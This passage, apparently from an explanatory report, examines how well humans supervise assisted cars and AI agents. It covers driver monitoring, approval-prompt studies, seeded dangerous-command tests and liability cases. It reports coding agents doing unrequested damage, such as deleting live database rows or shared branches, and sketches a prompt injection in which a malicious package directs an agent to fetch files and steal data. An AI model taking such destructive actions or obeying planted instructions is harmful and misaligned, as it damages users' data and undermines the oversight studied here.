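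In the Philadelphia crash on March 3, the camera made a different error, recording with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had one of their own men sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Each time, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield."

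That crash is weaker evidence about automation because the driver had been drinking and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, either of which might have caused a crash in an ordinary car. A car ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and investigators could not determine how long it had blocked her view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the posted speed would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding the collision.

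Two crashes cannot show how often drivers stop watching. But the gaps in the monitoring were part of the product's design, so they were not limited to these two drivers. The board concluded that Ford's timer "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction," and asked the company to make new cars add up short glances away from the road.

Even a perfect gaze monitor would not ensure that drivers take over in time, because a driver who is watching the road must also decide that the car is not going to act. The NTSB notes research in which drivers saw a hazard coming and still relied on the car to deal with it.

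### What happens when drivers take over

The largest public collection of such decisions is ADAS-TO, which has 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Wang and Zhou built it from the logs of cars that ran openpilot, an open-source driving system (*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, 2026). Each takeover is recorded in a clip that covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the automation switched off. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot was only recording while the carmaker's own system drove.

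Many takeovers are routine, such as when a driver wants to turn or has to stop at a red light. After reviewing the video, the researchers set these aside and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, they had begun to act before the automation disengaged.

This figure is weaker evidence of alertness than it appears. Pressing the brake is one of the ordinary ways to switch the automation off, so the driver's action naturally comes first. The typical gap between the driver's action and the switch-off was only 0.08 seconds. The figure does indicate that drivers often started the handover themselves.

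To see how well drivers coped, Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 40 meters behind another and gaining on it by 10 meters per second has a time to collision of four seconds. The situation usually became more dangerous after the driver took control. In 78.5% of the cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

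Some of that is physics. When a driver starts to brake, the gap keeps shrinking until the two cars are moving at the same speed. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. In the example, this is 2.5 meters per second squared, about a quarter of gravitational acceleration, and a driver needs a moment to brake that hard. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. An attentive driver in an ordinary car would presumably show a similar dip. The dataset doesn't show how much deeper the dip is when the driver has only been supervising.

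Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts then resolved within five seconds, meaning that the car stopped gaining on the one ahead or that time to collision returned to its earlier level. But they also reviewed 749 of the more serious takeovers separately and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on another. In 40% of those, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover.

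These rapid approaches also contain the best evidence in the dataset that supervision works. In 97 of them, the video shows a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared in the data late or did not match it. The recordings cannot establish that the carmaker's system failed to detect the vehicle, but if it did fail, the driver caught a failure the car could not have caught by itself.

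The dataset's most important limitation for the oversight claim is that it contains only occasions when the automation switched off. If a driver should have taken over but didn't, and the car got through anyway, there is no clip. The dataset therefore can't be used to calculate what share of dangerous situations drivers catch. Wang and Zhou say they would need continuous driving records to calculate how likely a takeover is. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers in the openpilot community, enthusiasts who may supervise better than the average owner or trust the technology more.

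### Drivers who say they stay alert

The best-known favorable study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), has a similar limitation. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined thousands of moments when Tesla drivers disengaged Autopilot. They concluded that the drivers remained fairly vigilant even though they used Autopilot for about a third of their miles. But their method was much better suited to finding dangers that drivers had responded to than dangers they had missed.

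Interviews can capture what people were thinking when nothing went wrong. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports 2024 interviews with 17 people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for at least six months. Several described supervision as real work, and one compared it to "babysitting". A military officer with experience monitoring aircraft systems said he was "always looking for it to make a mistake". A software developer said he had to watch both the traffic and the car, as if there were "almost 2 sets of drivers".

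Some drivers had also worked out sensible rules. They used the system on highways or familiar stretches and avoided it on city streets, where it made more bad decisions. One switched it off from time to time "just to stay sharp". A study that counts glances and warnings can easily miss these habits. They could prevent a good deal of harm, because a driver who never uses the system where it performs badly has fewer failures to catch.

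But the same people described lapses. The software developer with two sets of drivers to watch had once fallen asleep on the highway. A doctor said that an unexpected maneuver had made him more alert, but that on long drives "you could zone out" and not even remember that you were driving. A person can supervise carefully for most of a trip and stop paying attention for part of it, and the failure may come during that part.

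People also judge their own attention poorly. According to Ford's notes of a conversation about two weeks after the San Antonio crash, the driver said "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and he may have believed it. Mukherjee and colleagues recruited their interviewees partly through online groups of Tesla enthusiasts and referrals, so the interviewees may also take more interest in supervising than most owners do.

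Several of the drivers interviewed said that the car's mistakes kept them watching. One described having to "restart each trust again" after every software update, because the car might now behave differently. Similarly, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people in a simulator caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing.

If a car's mistakes are what keep drivers alert, they may stop paying attention to a better car while it still needs supervision. The NTSB cites research in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving when using a maker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than when using its earlier one. A salesman in the interview study said he remained ready to take over because, at intersections he had driven through "a hundred times", the car did the same thing 98 times and then, "out of the blue",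 did something different. A car that made the same mistake once in ten thousand passes would rarely remind him to stay alert, but he would still be responsible for catching the mistake.

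## Do people check what an AI agent asks them to approve?

An agent that asks for approval pauses and puts a question to its user, which should make supervision easier than it is for a driver, who has to notice trouble without help. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well people answer such questions, and Anthropic has published figures on what its customers approve. People miss a large share of the problems they should catch, but that share varies widely with what the screen shows them and how often something is wrong.

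### What one prompt asks of the user

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some exist only on the developer's computer, but remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues also use. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern to match the old ones, and asks to run a command that deletes every match. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar deletion from the company's log of its own agents' misbehavior.

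The developer sees the command and a one-line description. They have to work out which branches the pattern matches, remember whether a colleague still has unfinished work on any of them, and judge whether anyone could restore a deleted branch. They also have to decide whether "clean up" included the shared copies. That last question is the best reason to ask a person, because only the developer knows what they meant.

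Some prompts show even less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 incident reports, points out that prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. One of its examples is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A user who approves it without opening the script hasn't read what they're approving. The software developer Simon Willison imagines how an attacker could exploit this, with a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The program that fetches the files steals the data. A conscientious user might well approve that command, because fetching files before a test is normal.

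Even people who understand a command may disagree about whether it is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 agent actions by hand. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fair test of whether people check what they approve therefore needs commands that almost anyone would refuse.

Many developers say they check an agent's requests more closely when the requests seem risky or unexpected. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6%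 at requests they did not expect. One interviewee thought close reading would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

This strategy is sensible as long as the dangerous request stands out and the user is still paying attention when it arrives. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this figure is probably too low because it is self-reported.

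### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code in August 2026, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. Neither figure measures how many users read what they approve.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only that one and approve 99.9% of prompts, while a reviewer who never looks would approve 100%. Their approval rates are almost the same, even though only the first reviewer stops the dangerous prompt.

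Real users also reject harmless commands, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach, and those rejections hide the difference completely. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous prompts that the user catches, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user rejects anyway. The approval rate is then

1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

If one command in 1,000 is harmful (*p* = 0.001), users who reject every harmful command (*d* = 1) will have an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than users who reject none (*d* = 0). At a 97% approval rate, users reject 30 of every 1,000 commands, and at least 29 of those 30 are harmless. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have stopped reading or the agent may have become better at proposing things they want.

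A seeded test avoids this problem. The tester plants a known danger among ordinary prompts and counts how many people refuse it, which measures *d* directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this method, which it calls "habituation testing", for any firm that relies on human approval to control an agent. The firm shows reviewers proposals that contain material errors and blocks the actions before they take effect. The paper bases its recommendation on the sound point that if reviewers approve actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the firm's policy says.

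### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest such test in August 2026, when it announced the switch to automated review in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

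Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

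The software reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5% (bottom row). They caught about 15% of the commands that the software blocked. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Six catches are limited evidence, but they suggest that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to spot.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them after many harmless ones. But the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The rest may come from the testers' existing habits, commands they did not understand, or the setting.

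The decline also has a weakness as evidence. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people at different points. People who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show each tester the command.

### How far the result carries over

With a sample of this size, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether people behave the same way with their own code.

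The testers had nothing to lose, because any database the command deleted would have been in a test environment. Some of them may have reasonably concluded that nothing there could do any damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer who could lose a week of their own work would presumably check more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the test would overstate how carefully people check in ordinary use.

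Because each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, it is also unclear whether one tester in seven is always careful or every tester carefully checks one prompt in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing its reviewers well, but that would do little about the second. Planting several commands per person would have shown which explanation was right.

Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It sells the automated reviewer as part of Claude Code, and it used the experiment to justify a change that customers also like because it interrupts them less. It decided what to test and what to publish. The 89% would mean little if the reviewer blocked everything, but in an earlier company test it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. The experiment also compared the reviewer with typical human approval. Anthropic's own engineers wrote that for someone who checks every action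 carefully, switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression".

None of this would probably reverse the finding about people. Even if having a real stake tripled the catch rate, developers would still approve about six dangerous commands in ten. Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not keep them safe. His doubts were about Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden malicious instructions, which he wanted outsiders to confirm.

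Some harmful actions also got through in real projects, where users had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious damage that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either arrangement fails in ordinary use.

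### Users who turn the questions off

Many Claude Code users avoid some approval prompts by writing permission rules that allow a type of command without asking. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear from the announcement whether those two percentages are of all active users or only of users with rules.

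An interpreter rule, such as one that allows all Python commands, permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to a stranger. Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. Also, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

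The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Claude Code already lets the agent read and search files without asking, and many users have also pre-approved whole classes of command. The remaining requests should be somewhat less routine than the agent's work as a whole, which makes near-universal approval a little more worrying. A person who has turned off the checks isn't counted in the approval rate, however dangerous the commands the agent runs.

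User review played a part in 105 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the user had seen a prompt that did not make the effect clear (some reports involved both). Incident reports leave out the times when skipping the prompts did no harm, so they can't be used to measure how risky skipping them is. But they suggest that missing prompts are at least as serious a problem as unread ones.

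Users treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39% of them. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when changing course is easy, and it concerns something the user has opinions about. The rejections show that the same users who approve commands with little scrutiny will read and argue when they can answer the question. They don't show that people are good at catching harm, since few of them can be about danger.

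### Work that looks finished

A user should have more information when checking a finished result than when approving a single command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

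Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the required one, so laziness does not explain the missed defects. Many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or telling the agent to "check" its work, would probably not have exposed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not recognize the problem.

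Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People fixed 28% in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Some of this improvement may come from practice rather than feedback, and ordinary users rarely get feedback of that kind.

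In the study, a single success may also have made people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

People have similar trouble with a browsing agent's answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

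In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people this happened to noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible list of steps can reassure people even when the agent carried out one of them badly.

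For the third study, the researchers built an improved display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% for the ordinary display. The new display produced false reassurance among people who wrongly accepted an answer, as their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary display.

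### Plainer questions about everyday actions

The results are less bleak when people can understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software to each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had requested and seven went beyond it. Every action came with a plain-language description.

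One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the ones that overstepped (96 of 238), so they were clearly telling the two apart. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Approval also varied widely by action, with nearly everyone letting the assistant phone the airport but only a fifth letting it post publicly that the user was traveling.

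Yan judged actions by whether the user had requested them, but users may not mind an action they didn't request. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance, for example, may want it. Still, about a third of this group let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet. People may have been more relaxed because no real money or messages were at stake.

Yan's second group saw fewer prompts because a model handled eight of the safer actions for them, but they approved 46% of the overstepping actions, slightly more than the first group. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that people read each question more closely when they get fewer of them. In its model of a reviewer who tires, sending every action to a person is less safe than sending some of them. Yan's result does not refute this, because eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anybody.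 A third group wrote its own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the overstepping actions that came back to them. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

The most encouraging study is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 people tried to complete tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. They did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings that they could pause or skip. People avoided the trap more often when supervising than when acting alone in ten of the 16 tasks, and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it either way. With the pre-ticked box, 33% avoided the trap when acting alone and 80% when supervising. Participants also almost always examined the agent's explicit requests for confirmation, for example before it placed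 an order.

Operator was partly responsible for this result, since it avoided most of the traps on its own or stopped to ask. And because the participants were watching videos, they lost nothing by stopping the agent. They also tended to look only where the agent was working. One said that the agent had clicked on a product "for me" and that they had not seen the other products. But Operator asked rarely, at moments that users recognized as important, and they did read its questions.

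The studies that planted or counted errors can be set side by side, although they measured different things.

| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in code | Two tasks in six | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | A wrong answer | Two answers in three | 39–65% |
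| Yan, approval of every action | An action beyond the request | Seven actions in 18 | 60% |

The catch rate was lowest where danger was rarest. This is to be expected, since people who search luggage images also miss more targets when targets are rare. But the studies in the table differ in so many other ways that rarity may not be the reason. If it is, the higher catch rates are too optimistic for everyday work, where probably far fewer than one action in three is wrong.

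### Better aim or less checking?

The findings of Anthropic's February 2026 study are more favorable to experienced users. They let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more of its turns (around 9%, compared with 5%).

The favorable interpretation is that experienced users have learned where to focus their attention. Approving every step catches few problems, so they let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because people don't interrupt by reflex. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. On the most complex tasks, agents ask questions more often than users interrupt. These questions could also help if they are more like the plans that users often reject than the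 commands they approve with little scrutiny.

The other reading is that people check less as they grow used to the agent, and that the extra interruptions are mostly a side effect of no longer approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* explains that new users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt the agent midway. Once they stop approving steps, they have to interrupt the agent to make an objection they would have made at a prompt, so interruptions go up even if they object less often overall.

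Interruption rates per turn are also hard to compare because turns vary in length. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. If experienced users also give the agent longer jobs, each of their turns contains more opportunities to interrupt. Suppose new users interrupt 5% of turns that last ten minutes, and experienced users interrupt 9% of turns that last 20. New users then interrupt once every 200 minutes of agent work and experienced users once every 222, so experienced users interrupt slightly less often despite their higher rate per turn.

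The same puzzle comes up when people review an agent's code after it is finished. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes half as often. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

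Yu and colleagues lean toward habit as the explanation for the rising approval, rather than reviewers noticing that the agents had improved. The reviewers who became more approving also commented less, and the researchers argue that people whose trust was justified would keep inspecting just as closely. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean less inspection. A comment often points out a fault, so better code would get fewer comments even from a reviewer who read every line. The researchers also found that the changes had not become smaller and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, which is evidence against simpler work or general leniency. However, they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that real improvement would make the rising approval rational.

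Records of approvals and interruptions are not enough to answer this question, because they leave out errors that nobody caught. A developer would have to count harmful actions, including those discovered later, and calculate what share users stopped in time, comparing users with different levels of experience on tasks of similar difficulty. The timing of interruptions would also help. If experienced users are better at choosing when to interrupt, their interruptions should cluster just before damage occurs, and less often come after it or stop work that was going well.

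A seeded test would give a faster answer. In a session with automatic approval, there is no prompt to alter, so the developer would have to stage a harmful step in the agent's visible work, block it from taking effect, and see whether the user steps in. If experienced users caught more of these steps than new users did, the case that experienced users aim their monitoring better would be much stronger. Anthropic did not break down the results of its August experiment by experience with Claude Code. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better at finding defects than people who seldom did. That weakens the case, at least for reviewing code, but the finding comes from 36 people working on short exercises.

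## Who is held responsible when a supervised system fails?

Supervised deployment gives one person a duty to watch the system, while companies keep much of the control over it. Before an accident, each party may rely on another to check, so that no one feels fully responsible. If an accident happens, the blame can still fall mainly on whoever was nearest.

### Diffusion and the crumple zone

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated diffusion of responsibility in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

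Something similar can happen with a supervised machine without anyone being callous. The maker accepts a known weakness because a person is watching. The person relaxes because they assume the maker has tested the product, and the regulator allows the release because both are involved. Each can give a sensible reason for relying on the others.

When a supervised system fails, the blame often falls on the person operating it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the ethnographers' organization EPIC summarizes the idea. In aviation, for example, software flies a modern airliner for most of its journey, but American regulations hold the pilots responsible throughout, according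 to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described how people misattribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control" over an automated system. The concept does not cover a person who had control and misused it, because that person is at fault. Applying the concept to a real accident therefore means asking what the supervisor and everyone else could have done.

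### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat. She had much the same job as a Level 2 driver, although the system was not a Level 2 product, because Uber had designed it to drive the whole 11.2-mile test route.

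The NTSB's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard unless braking could prevent the crash altogether, which left Vasquez to respond.

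A television show had been streaming on the operator's account for the entire trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Earlier that night, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. This time she was looking down until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

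Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this account. According to Newsday (2023), they said she was reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. In these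 simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking prevented the collision in 17 cases and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban. It fired nine and retrained nine. The company therefore had evidence that operators were not always watching the road while it was removing their backup.

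Responsibility had spread well beyond the car. Uber's design relied on the operator to brake, and its managers largely relied on operators to report themselves or one another. Arizona required only that somebody be able to direct the car if necessary, and Uber did not have to apply to test it. Federal regulators invited developers to submit a safety assessment but did not require one.

The criminal case was against Vasquez alone. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed Uber's role because the local office had worked with the company. In a one-page letter that gave no reasons, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised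 probation. The prosecutor in her case told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time after Uber put her in the car alone.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had enough control to prevent the death, and the limits of human attention did not force her to stream television at work. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed safeguards that might have made up for her lapse. The company did face some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test program, as Meyer (2019) reported. When Uber resumed testing elsewhere that December, it had put a second person back in the car, added real-time monitoring of the operator's attention, and changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on, all of which it could have done before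 the crash.

### A jury divides the fault

A criminal court convicts or acquits, but a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, as a Miami jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

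The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

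Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, but Bloom had refused to end the case before trial on that ground. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought that drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual displayed on the car's touchscreen.

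The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited the roads where Autopilot would work, installed a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and added automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The camera argument is the most relevant to supervised deployment, because the plaintiffs were claiming that Tesla should have planned for inattentive drivers.

Business groups defend Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom threats, and that large verdicts will discourage carmakers from adding safety technology. The point about phantom braking is fair. The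 brief is less convincing when it claims that no buyer would have expected the other two features, a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways, because Cadillac had offered a hands-free system with both since 2017. However, McGee might still have looked for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and a camera's warning might have come too late.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce them from $200 million to roughly $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is for briefs filed on July 9, 2026.

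Juries seldom get to divide responsibility this way. Most suits over Tesla crashes end in dismissal or settlement, and Tesla turned down a chance to settle *Benavides* for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). It also mattered who the victims were. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first such case with a victim outside the car. Blaming the driver is a weaker defense when the victim never agreed to using Autopilot.

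### When the driver is the cause

Companies sometimes blame the driver because the driver caused the crash. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, Texas, drove straight through an intersection where it had to turn and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that the driver told the sheriff's office he had been using Tesla's self-driving technology.

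Three days later, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the pedal stayed down even after the crash (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Tesla has an obvious interest in this account, but in July investigators backed its central point. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

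On those facts, the driver caused the crash, not the software, but that doesn't settle how much he is to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, but that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

A maker can be liable even when pedal data show that the driver was accelerating. McGee was also pressing the accelerator in Key Largo, and the jury still assigned a third of the fault to Tesla. But the Katy crash is a good reason not to assume that every supervisor who is blamed had little control over the failure.

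### The chain behind a software agent

A car has a driver and a maker, but a software agent can involve more parties. Suppose a programmer at an online shop uses one company's coding agent, which runs on another company's model, and the agent deletes the shop's customer records. The model maker trained the system that chose the command. The product maker decided when the agent would ask for permission. The shop gave the programmer access to live data, and the programmer approved the command. Any of the four could have prevented the loss, and each could reasonably have expected another to do so.

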